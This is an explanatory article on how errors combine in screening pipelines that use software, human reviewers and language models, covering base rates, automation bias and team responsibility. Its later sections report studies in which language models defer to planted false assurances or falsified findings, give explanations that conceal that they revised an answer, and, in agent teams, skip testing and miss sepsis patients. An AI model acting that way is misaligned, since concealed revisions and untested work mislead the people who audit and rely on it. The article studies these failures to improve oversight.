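# Errors and responsibility in screening pipelines that combine AI and human review

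## How errors combine when screening is split into stages

A screening pipeline sorts many cases in stages so that only some receive a closer look or an action. Hospitals use such pipelines for mammograms, welfare offices for benefit claims, immigration services for visa applications and online platforms for posts and accounts. In many of them, software now checks every case, a person reviews the ones it flags, and another body, such as a clinic or a police force, acts on those that remain. Splitting the work this way saves a lot of labour, but it also changes how often the whole pipeline errs and whether it tends to miss cases or raise false alarms. The accuracy of any single stage is a poor guide to either.

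A bank might screen payments for fraud in three stages. A program scores every payment. An analyst reviews the payments with high scores and clears most of them. A senior officer reviews the rest and decides whether to freeze the account. A flag is a stage's mark that a case may be what the screen is meant to find, and a true case is one that is, here a fraudulent payment. A stage's discards are the payments it clears that no later stage examines. A fraud among the discards is discovered only if something outside the pipeline, such as a customer's complaint, reveals it.

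Sensitivity and the false-positive rate describe how well a stage works. Sensitivity is the share of true cases (those the screen is meant to find) that the stage flags, and a true case it doesn't flag is a miss. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent cases (in medicine, healthy ones) that the stage flags, and each of these is a false alarm. Specificity is one minus the false-positive rate. The base rate is the share of all cases entering the stage that are true. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are true. It depends on sensitivity, the false-positive rate and the base rate, and anyone who has to act on a flag needs to know it.

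### What a flag is worth

Write b for the base rate, s for the sensitivity and f for the false-positive rate. Out of N cases, N × b are true, and the stage flags N × b × s of them. The other N × (1 − b) are innocent, and the stage flags N × (1 − b) × f of those. Divide the true flags by all the flags and N drops out:

positive predictive value = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

This is Bayes' rule for a test with two outcomes. When true cases are rare, 1 − b is close to 1, so false alarms far outnumber true flags unless f is also tiny. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) gives the example of a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for both the sick and the healthy, and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Among a million people, the test flags 99 of the 100 who are sick and 9,999 of the 999,900 who are well. Someone who tests positive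 therefore has about a 1% chance of being sick.

When targets are rare, the share of alarms that are genuine depends almost entirely on the false-positive rate. Axelsson showed this for software that detects computer break-ins. He assumed a million log records a day, 20 of them left by intruders. Even a detector that caught all 20 would need a false-positive rate of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be genuine. At that false-positive rate, cutting the detection rate from 100% to 70% lowered the share of genuine alarms only from 66% to 58%.

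Bayes' rule has a second form that suits pipelines better. The odds of an event are its probability divided by one minus its probability, and the likelihood ratio of a flag is s / f, the rate at which a stage flags true cases over the rate at which it flags innocent ones. A flag multiplies the odds by that ratio. Suppose also that the stages err independently: among the true cases, and separately among the innocent ones, a mistake at one stage makes a mistake at another neither more nor less likely. Then the ratios simply multiply, as *Agentic Security* (2026), a survey of tools that use language models to probe computer systems for weaknesses, sets out for a two-stage detector. For three stages:

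odds after = odds before × (s₁ / f₁) × (s₂ / f₂) × (s₃ / f₃)

### A million payments

In this example, the bank screens 1,000,000 payments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent, and the three stages err independently. The rates in the table are invented but plausible.

| Stage | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | True cases passed on | Innocent cases passed on | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before screening | – | – | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.1% |
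| 1. Software | 90% | 5% | 900 | 49,950 | 1.8% |
| 2. Analyst | 80% | 10% | 720 | 4,995 | 12.6% |
| 3. Senior officer | 90% | 10% | 648 | about 500 | 56% |

The odds form gives the same answer. The odds of fraud start at 1 to 999, and the likelihood ratios of the three stages are 18, 8 and 9, which multiply to 1,296. The final odds are 1,296 to 999, or about 1.3 to 1, which is a probability of 56%. Three stages that are each mediocre on their own narrow a pool with one fraud per thousand payments to a list in which more than half the entries are frauds.

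The three stages together miss 352 frauds. The software misses 100, the analyst clears 180 and the officer clears 72, so the analyst misses more frauds than the software does. Fraud is also more common among the payments cleared at each later stage. About one in 9,500 of the payments that the software clears is fraudulent, compared with one in 250 for the analyst and one in 63 for the officer. A payment that the officer has cleared is nearly as likely to be fraudulent as one that the software has just flagged.

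The software passes 50,850 payments to the analyst, and all but 900 are innocent, so the analyst's workload depends almost entirely on the software's false-positive rate. *Low Cost Two-Stage Fabric Defect Detection at the Edge* (2026) reports a measured example in which a lightweight screener decided which camera frames of cloth a larger model should inspect. Only 8% of the 249 frames showed a defect, but the screener forwarded 53% of all frames, and 113 of the 133 it forwarded had no defect.

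Uddin, Ferdous and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Multi-Stage Pipelines*, traced the misses in a working cascade for photographs of the retina. A gate removed healthy eyes, a router assigned the rest to groups of diseases, and specialist classifiers named the disease. The two early, coarser stages caused most of the misses. Of 1,719 true instances of disease, the gate lost 18.6%, the router 15.6% and the specialists 6.7%, which left 59.0% detected. A single model of the same type that judged every disease at once detected 62.1%, although the cascade did slightly better at getting every label on an image right, because its gate was good at clearing healthy eyes. On a separate set of images, lowering the gate's threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 raised the share of diseased eyes that got through only from 84.5% to 89.6%, and cut the share of healthy eyes that the gate cleared from 91.2% to 79.9%.

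### Two rules for combining stages

The bank uses an all-must-flag rule, freezing an account only if every stage flags the payment. Under the alternative, an any-can-flag rule, one flag is enough. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* (Böttcher, D’Orsogna and Chou, 2025) gives the formulas for any number of independent tests. When all must flag, the overall sensitivity is the product of the stages' sensitivities, and the overall false-positive rate is the product of their false-positive rates, so both fall with every added stage. When any can flag, the miss rates and the specificities are multiplied instead, so sensitivity and the false-positive rate both rise.

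Suppose the bank switched to the any-can-flag rule with the same software, analyst and officer, each now examining all million payments. A fraud would go undetected only if all three missed it, with probability 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.2%, so the bank would catch 998 frauds. An innocent payment would go through only if all three cleared it, with probability 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 77%. The bank would flag the other 23% of innocent payments and freeze about 230,000 accounts as a result. Of all the frozen accounts, 0.4% would belong to fraudsters.

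Under either rule, adding tests increases one kind of error and reduces the other, so the common remark that errors compound along a chain is half right. If every test must flag a case, misses accumulate and false alarms fall. The reverse happens if any one test can flag it. Böttcher and colleagues recommend requiring every test to flag a case when the base rate is low, because most mistakes are then false alarms, and accepting a flag from any test when the base rate is high, because most are then misses. The choice also depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is, and a hospital may accept many false alarms to avoid one missed cancer. With three tests, a majority vote is also possible. If each test has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, requiring two flags out of three raises both to about 97%, but every case then needs at least two tests, which removes most of the labour saving that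 motivated the pipeline.

Under the all-must-flag rule, the early stages should be lenient. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change*, an article on tests for neglected tropical diseases, describes how HIV testing does this by using a highly sensitive test first, then a highly specific one for those who test positive. Viola and Jones (2001), in *Fast and Robust Classification using Asymmetric AdaBoost and a Detector Cascade*, applied the idea to a face detector with 38 stages. An image has about 50,000 windows to check and at most a few dozen faces. Their detector found over 90% of faces with about one false alarm per million windows. If all 38 stages had performed equally, each would have had to pass 99.7% of the faces but could also have passed almost 70% of everything else. Viola and Jones concluded that a stage should aim for very high detection and a modest false-positive rate rather than try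 to minimise its total errors. A program tuned to be as accurate as possible on its own may therefore be a bad first stage.

Some screens flag anyone who collects enough weak signals. Such a screen behaves more like the loose rule than the strict one, even though it looks strict. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) considers a system that checks people against 1,000 indicators, each of which has a 0.5% chance of matching an innocent person. The probability that 15 indicators chosen in advance all match is about 3 × 10⁻³⁵, which is effectively zero. But if the system flags anyone who matches any 15 of the 1,000, there are an enormous number of combinations that can trigger a flag. An innocent person matches five indicators on average, and in a city of a million innocent people, about 226 would match at least 15 and be flagged.

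### When a later stage inherits the flag

The fall from 49,950 false alarms to 500 depends on the analyst and the officer judging each flag independently. If each of them instead confirms half of the false flags they receive, and their sensitivities stay the same, the analyst passes on 24,975 innocent payments and the officer 12,488. The bank catches the same 648 frauds as before but freezes 25 times as many innocent accounts. About 5% of the final list is fraudulent, compared with 1.8% before the two human checks and 56% if those checks had been independent.

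The errors of two stages are dependent when they fall on the same cases more often than chance would produce. One source of dependence is shared evidence, since two checks that read the same misleading record will tend to make the same mistake. Another is the machine's flag, because a reviewer who sees it may rely on it. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output against one's own evidence or to miss what the machine did not flag. The strength of this tendency is an empirical question.

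A second stage could realistically confirm half of the first stage's false positives even if the first stage's result doesn't influence it. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) analyses data on patients in Oxford who had the same stool test for bowel cancer twice. The first test flagged 129 of the 1,299 people without cancer. The repeat test flagged 111, or 8.5%, so with independent errors it should have flagged about 11 of the 129 again, but it flagged 63. The test detects blood, and someone who bleeds for a harmless reason will presumably often still be bleeding at the second test.

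The same data show that dependent tests can miss the same cases. Fanshawe and colleagues calculated that if the tests were independent and either positive result counted, sensitivity would be 99.0% and specificity 81.1%. The observed figures were 90.0% and 86.4%. Sensitivity was lower than predicted because the first test missed one cancer and the repeat missed it too, though the estimate is very uncertain because only ten of the patients had cancer. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* gives the general rule that, when test results are positively correlated, the second test is more sensitive among people the first has flagged and less sensitive among those it has cleared.

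A correction term turns the independent formula into an exact one. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of a bowel disease in sheep, adds the covariance, a measure of how far two results vary together:

false-positive rate when both must flag = f₁ × f₂ + covariance among innocent cases

In the stool-test data, f₁ × f₂ is 0.8%, but the observed rate was 4.8%. The covariance accounts for the other four percentage points, which is more than four-fifths of the false alarms that remained after both tests.

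The effect of dependence also has limits, which Böttcher and colleagues derive from inequalities that hold however the tests are related. If each stage keeps the rates in the table, measured over all million payments, and the overlap between stages can follow any pattern, the pipeline will catch between 600 and 800 of the 1,000 frauds and produce between 0 and 49,950 false alarms. Knowing each stage's accuracy separately is therefore enough to estimate the number of frauds caught fairly well, but not the number of innocent customers harmed.

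*Agentic Security* models a second stage that copies the first some fraction of the time and judges independently otherwise. As that fraction rises to one, the second stage's likelihood ratio falls to exactly 1, so its flag adds no information. Two differently worded prompts to the same language model come close to this extreme, and the survey describes such a pair as "one detector with extra latency".

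An analyst who sometimes copies the software's verdict passes on some frauds that an independent analyst would have closed by mistake, a benefit that discussions of rubber-stamping tend to leave out. However, an analyst who copies the verdict in four cases out of nine, and judges the rest with the usual 10% false-positive rate, will also confirm half of the false flags. If the officer does the same, about 756 frauds reach the end instead of 648, but still only 5.7% of the cases on the final list are frauds. Accepting more false flags to catch more fraud might be tolerable for a bank that can reverse a freeze in an hour, but not for a police force making arrests.

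### The "95% per stage" sum

A common way to estimate a pipeline's accuracy is to multiply the accuracies of its stages. Ten stages at 95% give 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. In *meta-pipe*, Lin and Yeh (2026) make this calculation for their ten-stage system, which uses language models to produce reviews of medical research, and then explain why it substantially overstates the problem. In *A Pragmatic View Of AI Agents In The Enterprise*, the consultancy Oliver Wyman calculates that an AI agent with 80% reliability per step fails a five-step task about 70% of the time. *CornViT* (2026) reports accuracies of 94%, 94% and 91% for the three stages of a system that grades corn kernels. These multiply to about 80%, but the paper leaves a direct test of the whole pipeline for later work.

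The multiplication is correct for a production line on which every step must succeed, no later step repairs an earlier fault, and faults at different steps are unrelated. It also assumes that one accuracy figure applies to every case, which is badly wrong for a screening pipeline because true and innocent cases can have very different error rates. Suppose ten stages make independent errors, each with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Under the all-must-flag rule, the pipeline flags a true case with probability 60%, as the multiplication predicts, but it flags an innocent case with probability 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. With one true case per thousand, it classifies 99.96% of cases correctly. A pipeline that flagged nothing would still classify 99.9% correctly, so overall accuracy can be misleading when true cases are rare. Under the any-can-flag rule, 60% of innocent cases escape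 a flag and practically no true case is missed.

The 60% figure also assumes that the ten stages err independently. The pipeline's sensitivity would be 95% if every stage missed the same true cases, and 50% if no two stages missed the same one, so 60% is near the bottom of the possible range. Real pipelines probably do better than 60%, because cases that are hard for one stage tend to be hard for the others.

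Human reviewers who work after the screening software can correct its false alarms but not its misses, because they never see the payments it clears. Lin and Yeh's main objection, that people at the decision points correct errors, therefore holds only for false alarms in a screening pipeline. They concede that in their own system, a study wrongly excluded at the screening stage is missing from every later analysis.

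### The base rate changes at every handover

In *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021) asked 553 primary-care practitioners in the United States about a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test for it with 100% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The practitioners' median estimate of the chance that someone with a positive result has the disease was 95%, but the correct answer is 2%.

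This mistake is base-rate neglect, and the bank's analyst is in almost exactly the same position as those practitioners. The software classifies 949,950 of the million payments correctly, so its vendor can truthfully describe it as 95% accurate, but only 1.8% of the payments it flags are fraudulent. An analyst who takes the vendor's figure as the probability that a flagged payment is fraudulent overestimates that probability by a factor of more than 50, and will be too quick to read every ambiguous detail in the file as a sign of fraud.

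The right base rate to start from also changes between stages. It is 0.1% for payments reaching the software, 1.8% for those reaching the analyst and 12.6% for those reaching the officer. Suppose a payment has a feature that is ten times as common among frauds as among innocent payments, and that played no part in the earlier decisions. The chance of fraud is then 1% if the payment is unscreened, 15% if it has reached the analyst and 59% if it has reached the officer. Staff who move between stages, or who write guidance for several at once, can easily use the wrong base rate.

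A subtler mistake is to count the software's flag twice. The flag is already included in the 1.8%, since the payment would not be in the queue without it. An analyst who knows the 1.8% and then treats the flag as a further reason for suspicion arrives at a probability of about 24%.

Morgan and colleagues found that practitioners' errors came mostly from their estimates of how likely disease was before any test. In a scenario about a 45-year-old woman with no risk factors or symptoms, their median estimate of the chance of breast cancer was 5%, against 0.2% to 0.3% in the research literature. Their adjustments for the test result ranged from accurate to much too large, depending on the test. *Musculoskeletal surgeons use mixed reasoning rather than pure Bayesian strategies* also reports base-rate neglect among specialists. It gives a counterintuitive example in which a suspected wrist fracture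 with a prior probability of 5% is still only about 15% likely after a positive scan with 85% sensitivity and 75% specificity. Counting cases, as in the table of payments, makes such problems easier. *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning* reports that people handle screening results more efficiently with a tree diagram filled in with counts. A bank could also show the queue's recent share of true cases at the top of the analyst's screen.

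### Thresholds tuned for a pipeline that has since changed

Most stages flag a case when its score, or a reviewer's degree of suspicion, passes a threshold. A good threshold depends on which cases reach the stage. *Case-Level Verification in Scanner-LLM Cascades* (2026), a study of language models that check a security scanner's alerts, defines a later stage's tradeoff as the number of true cases lost for each false alarm removed. In the million-payment example, the analyst loses one fraud for every 250 false alarms removed, and the officer loses one for every 62.

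Suppose the vendor now tightens the software, so that its false-positive rate drops from 5% to 1% and its sensitivity from 90% to 80%. The analyst's queue shrinks to 800 frauds and 9,990 innocent payments. The analyst and the officer apply the same standards as before, but the analyst now loses one fraud for every 56 false alarms removed, and the officer one for every 14. A bank willing to lose one fraud only if at least 50 false alarms are removed would find the officer's stage worth keeping before the update but not after it. If the vendor instead loosens the software, to a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 10%, the final list contains 684 frauds and about 1,000 innocent payments. That is twice as many innocent payments as under the original settings, and the share of true cases drops from 56% to 41%.

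These figures hold the later stages' sensitivities and false-positive rates fixed, which makes the pipeline look better than it is. Changing an early stage also changes which cases reach the later ones, and a stage that worked well on one mix of difficult cases may do worse on another. In Viola and Jones's face detector, the later stages were trained on the non-faces that earlier stages had let through, so two cascades with different early stages had different training examples for their later stages, even though both began with the same data.

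Uddin and colleagues met a small version of the problem in their single-model system. They averaged the model's scores over four flipped copies of each image, which should make the scores more reliable. Detection fell by 1.5 percentage points with the old thresholds, but rose to 2.9 points above the original when they retuned the thresholds on the averaged scores. Larger shifts are easy to produce. If the surveillance system in Pollanen's example grew from 1,000 indicators to 2,000 and still flagged anyone with 15 matches, an innocent person would match ten on average, and false alerts in the city of a million would rise from 226 to about 83,000.

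The remedy in the statistical literature is to set the thresholds for all stages together. Fanshawe and colleagues describe a search for combinations of thresholds that meet a target for the full sequence. The search requires each later stage's accuracy on the cases that earlier stages send it. An organisation that learns the truth mainly about flagged cases will have distorted figures for this accuracy, a problem known as verification bias. If a person performs the later stage, the search also requires measuring how that person judges cases that already carry a flag, since their accuracy on unmarked files may be quite different.

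## Experiments on people and machines that check a machine's work

A second check helps most when the checker and the first stage make mistakes on different cases. Researchers have measured how often that happens by giving people, and more recently language models, a first result that is sometimes wrong. Some checkers accepted most of the wrong results, and others rejected most of them. Much of the difference comes from what the checkers had seen beforehand and how the researchers counted mistakes.

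### Wrong suggestions on the screen

In the best-known experiment, which Dratsch and colleagues ran in 2023, 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with a suggested rating next to each image. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from an AI system, but the researchers had simulated it. The first 10 suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews this experiment alongside other studies of AI in diagnosis.

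Nobody in this experiment rated the mammograms without a suggestion. The correct suggestions presumably raised the 80%, so part of the 60-point gap reflects help from good advice rather than harm from bad advice. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, a 2025 study, includes a comparison without AI. Nine readers judged 20 brain scans twice, with and without AI. On scans where the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery), inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable without the AI and 23% with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 60% to 47%, and very experienced readers stayed at 63%. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, so the result for the very experienced group is weak evidence that experience protects readers from wrong suggestions.

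A study of pathologists found an apparently much smaller effect. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with a real AI system's prediction on the screen. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the share of tumour cells that direct DNA sequencing requires. In 38 of the 560 assessments with AI, or about 7%, an expert who had been right alone followed a wrong AI prediction and gave a wrong answer.

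Most of the gap between this 7% and the mammogram results comes from a difference in denominators. Rosbach and colleagues divided by all assessments, including those in which the AI was right, whereas the low scores in the mammogram experiment cover only the 30% of cases with a wrong suggestion. A drop of 60 percentage points on 30% of cases amounts to 18% of all assessments, and the very experienced readers' drop of 37 points amounts to 11%. More than half of the pathology experts had over 15 years' experience, so 11% is the fairer comparison. Even 11% is probably too high, because the drop is measured from accuracy with correct advice rather than accuracy with no advice.

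Other differences in design could explain the rest. The radiologists had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row. The pathologists' system was very accurate on only about half of the images, and the screen showed which cells it had detected, so an expert could sometimes see where it had gone wrong. The scoring also missed some of the AI's influence, because an expert who moved an estimate from 60% to 40% to agree with the AI would still be above the 25% line. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the AI's prediction had a weight of 0.44 and the expert's own earlier estimate had a weight of 0.55. But some of the 38 reversals may have had nothing to do with the AI. People who repeat a difficult estimate after two weeks will sometimes cross the line by chance, and no group repeated the task without AI.

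The AI brought the experts' estimates closer to the truth on average. Without time pressure, the mean error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. Yet when experts switched sides of the 25% line to agree with the AI, they went from right to wrong 38 times and from wrong to right only 29 times, so better average estimates don't guarantee better decisions at a threshold. Experts switched from right to wrong in 19 of 280 assessments both with and without a ten-second countdown, but with the countdown their estimates in those cases were off by 28 points on average instead of 19.

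Sánchez concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single or limited studies, which do not establish how large or lasting the effects are. In one of these studies, doctors' rate of finding precancerous growths in colonoscopies without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after their clinics started using AI routinely. This may reflect a gradual loss of skill, but the study compared periods before and after, so something else may have changed. A check by a reviewer whose skill had declined would add less, even if the machine's result were hidden from them.

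### Sharing the work with a reliable partner

Automation bias also includes missing what the machine did not flag, which matters in pipelines where a person looks at every case after software has marked some of them. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) had 42 students search 320 images of circuit boards for defects. One group worked alone, and the other received boards that a robot had supposedly inspected first, with red marks on the defects it had found. The robot marked every defect in the first three-quarters of the images, then missed five. People working after the robot found 3.3 of these five on average, compared with 4.2 for people working alone, so they missed about twice as many (34% versus 16%).

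The students could see the boards only through a small window that they moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record where they looked and for how long. Both groups covered almost the whole surface and did not rush. Cymek and colleagues suggest that people paired with the robot searched the boards but paid less attention to what they saw. They interpret this as possible social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a shared task than into one done alone. If the same happens in an office, a manager who checks only that reviewers open every file and spend long enough on it will not notice their reduced attention.

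The loss was small compared with what the second inspection added. The robot marked 91 of the 96 defects. Assuming people left its correct marks in place, the robot and the person together found about 94, and would have found about 95 if the person had searched as well as someone working alone.

In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) tested pairs of people who searched images for rare targets, one after the other, in a task modelled on reading mammograms. Second inspectors who could see the first inspectors' marks spent significantly less time on the images than the first inspectors did, but found about as many targets and raised fewer false alarms. When the marks were hidden, neither the first nor the second inspectors reduced their effort. Pairs found more targets than people working alone, whether or not the marks were visible.

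The earlier studies that Cymek reviews suggest that loafing depends on how reliable the partner is. People checking a document after a highly reliable colleague spent less time on it and missed more errors, but people who followed a less reliable colleague did not. In a test of inspections for flaws in metal, where the first inspectors had found only 66% of the flaws, the second inspectors showed no sign of loafing. An organisation that improves its first stage of checking may therefore get less from its second. In some cases a second person may not help at all, as in two aviation studies where two-person crews noticed no more autopilot failures than individuals did.

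Loafing may explain the result of the robot experiment, but so may the rarity of the defects, since rarity alone makes people miss more. The people working alone had 96 defects to find, while those working after the robot had only five unmarked ones, none of which appeared until the last quarter of the task.

### When there is almost nothing to find

In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues showed that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people in the study missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Later experiments found the same effect with mammograms, skin lesions, baggage scans and road hazards. Training does not remove it. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in radiologists and airport security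 staff.

The usual explanation is that people who rarely find anything stop looking sooner. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* cites eye-tracking studies in which more than a third of the cancers that radiologists missed were in areas they had never looked at directly. When targets are rare, someone who stops early is still right about nearly every image, so experience does little to correct the habit.

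Cancer is very rare in breast screening, with three or four cases per thousand women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. Experiments usually include a far higher proportion of cancers, because otherwise readers would need thousands of images to produce a usable result. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* found that radiologists reading such an enriched set had markedly higher sensitivity and markedly lower specificity than the original screening assessments. This may be partly because radiologists are more careful, or more willing to flag images, when they know they are in a study. Whatever the cause, a reviewer's sensitivity is probably higher in an experiment than at work.

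The same caution applies to experiments on automation bias, because a machine's mistake is also a target the reviewer has to find. In the mammogram experiment, the machine's suggestions were wrong 30% of the time. If a reviewer used software that was wrong in 2% of cases, they would see mistakes much less often and might be even less likely to notice them.

Sorting by software reduces the problem for some reviewers and worsens it for others. In the bank example, fraud is much more common in the analyst's queue than among all payments, so the analyst's search is less discouraging than it would be without the software. An employee who checked the payments the software cleared would find almost no fraud.

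Researchers have had little success in making people better at finding rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues, including forcing people to answer more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that increased detection interrupted normal work with bursts of images in which targets were common and searchers learned whether they had been right, but it also produced more false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting extra test images with known targets did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each image. In one 2025 experiment, false feedback about performance reduced the tendency to miss rare targets, but an employer is unlikely to be able to mislead its staff for long.

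### Language models as the second check

Many pipelines now give the second check to a language model, which doesn't get tired or bored but can still defer to the first stage. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) studied models that look for security flaws in program code with the help of notes from an analysis tool. The researchers planted false assurances, which claimed that a missing safety check was present, and false alarms, which claimed that an existing check was missing. They compared the effect of each with that of true notes about the same lines of code, using 11 model configurations and 16,572 audits.

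False assurances significantly reduced the detection of real flaws in five of the 11 configurations, by 11 to 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy in any of them. The model deepseek-chat disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it in a separate request to verify each claim, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. It could therefore identify most of the false assurances, but usually did not check them unless asked. An alarm directs the model to a particular line, where it finds the check that the alarm says is missing, while an assurance makes further checking seem unnecessary. If this holds outside program code, a model should be better at clearing a first stage's false alarms than at catching problems in cases that the first stage wrongly marked as safe.

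*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) describes an experiment in which four Claude models answered yes-or-no questions about medical images and were then given a false finding. Claude Opus 5 abandoned a correct answer in 1 of 13 cases when the finding came from a software tool, and in 10 of 13 when it came as a sentence attributed to a radiologist. The smaller Haiku 4.5 did so in more than 80% of cases under both conditions. The experiment was a pilot with 20 images, and the tool's finding was structured data while the radiologist's was ordinary text, so the radiologist's supposed authority may not be the only reason for the difference in Opus 5's results.

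The models almost never mentioned in their explanations that the new finding conflicted with their first answer. They often cited the image as the reason for the wrong answer, and in one case Opus 5 described a lung feature in a way that contradicted its earlier description. Roy and colleagues conclude that an auditor who read such an explanation would see a confident reading of the image and no sign that the model had revised its answer.

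Errors can also become harder to recognise as later stages rewrite them. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, planted 346 wrong figures in a pipeline of four language-model agents that turned company filings into a written analysis. The first extracted figures, the second calculated changes and ratios, the third wrote the text and the fourth reviewed it without access to the filings. GPT-4o, also without access to them, detected 72% of the errors after the first stage and 51% after the last. A wrong cost figure may look odd in a list of numbers but plausible once it has become a growth rate in a sentence about supply problems.

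Some of the decline may occur because errors drop out when an agent rewrites the text, while the detection rates still count all 346 errors at every stage. When Singh and Pawar ran the pipeline on another model without any checks, 61% of the planted errors survived to the final report. Automatic checks after every handover reduced this to 16%, while a single check at the end left 58%. The comparison favours the early checks because they could pass corrections to the next agent, whereas the final check could only report errors. Checking a figure before anyone relies on it is sensible, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from timing alone.

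### Teams in which nobody tests the whole

Diffusion of responsibility occurs when each participant does or checks less because others are also responsible. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) measured it in teams of Claude models. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions required a sensitivity of at least 95% and an average cost of at most $1,000 per patient, but no program could achieve both. In some runs a single agent did the whole job, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight programmers.

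Programs written by teams of agents missed more sepsis cases than programs written by a single agent. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the teams' sensitivity was 59 percentage points lower. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. Tests of a single agent therefore do not predict how a team of the same agents will behave.

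Srinivasan and colleagues used another model to review the transcripts of the sepsis runs. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program on real data, less likely to discover that it was missing patients, and less likely to try to fix the problem once they found it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents. The reviewing model had access to each run's outcome, which could have biased its judgments, although it had to support each one with a quotation. On the news task, the same behaviours explained much less of the gap.

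### Remedies that researchers have tested

One remedy is to have the reviewer decide before seeing the machine's answer. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten datasets in which people judged items such as skin lesions, faked videos and news headlines. In some of them, people answered first and could then revise their answer after seeing the AI's. Across all ten, people who disagreed with the AI kept their own correct answer 80% of the time when the AI was wrong, but adopted the AI's answer only 34% of the time when it was right. Committing to an answer first may protect reviewers from bad advice but also make them reject good advice.

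Deciding first helped language models less, improving accuracy under false assurances by only 5 percentage points in Liu and Gao's development tests. Telling the model to treat assurances as unverified claims improved accuracy by 18 points at first, but the gain was much smaller and not statistically significant when the test was repeated on new code. Using a separate request to verify each claim, then showing the model the refuted ones, worked better. This raised deepseek-chat's accuracy from 54% to 66% on new code, though the gain for a second model was half as large and could have been due to chance.

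Berger and colleagues recommend having a person and an AI judge each case independently. If they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer decides. The researchers simulated this procedure by combining judgments people had already made without AI. In all ten datasets, the procedure was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, by 4.5 percentage points on average. The second person had to decide 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

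The advantage depended on the AI usually being right, as it was in 77% of cases. When it was right, the independent method was about 10 points more accurate than giving advice. When it was wrong, the method was about 12 points less accurate, because people working independently often made the same mistake as the AI.

Nearly all the flagged payments that reach the bank's analyst are false alarms, so the analyst would disagree with the software on about 89% of them, and every disagreement would need a second person. It is also hard to keep the analyst's judgment independent of the software's, since an analyst who receives only flagged payments knows the software flagged each one. Mixing in an equal number of cleared payments would hide which ones were flagged, but it would double the workload and halve the share of fraud in the queue.

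The most reliable remedy for teams of agents was to put one agent in charge of safety and give the whole team a written safety specification. In the sepsis task, Srinivasan and colleagues had the manager appoint one of the eight programmers as safety lead, who was responsible for the finished program and could change any part of it. Across the five models, appointing a safety lead raised sensitivity by 26 percentage points over the ordinary team, and by 32 points when the manager also wrote the specification. The specification alone raised it by 15 points, apparently by making the agents more cautious, since they did not test the program more often.

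Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety did not close the gap, and neither did requiring them to report concerns to the manager. Adding reviewers did not reliably close it either, even when they were told to consider the safety of the whole system. The safety lead had the duty to examine the finished program and the authority to repair it. However, all the agents were Claude models, and the two goals conflicted, so the higher sensitivity meant treating more patients who did not have sepsis.

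## Breast screening with AI as a sorter or reader

Breast screening programmes relied on a second check long before they had AI, and researchers have now tested AI in them on hundreds of thousands of women. Most missed cancers are eventually found, because a cancer that the readers overlook tends to grow until it causes symptoms or shows up at the next screen. Researchers can therefore count missed cancers as well as false alarms, though the misses take years to appear.

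### How double reading works

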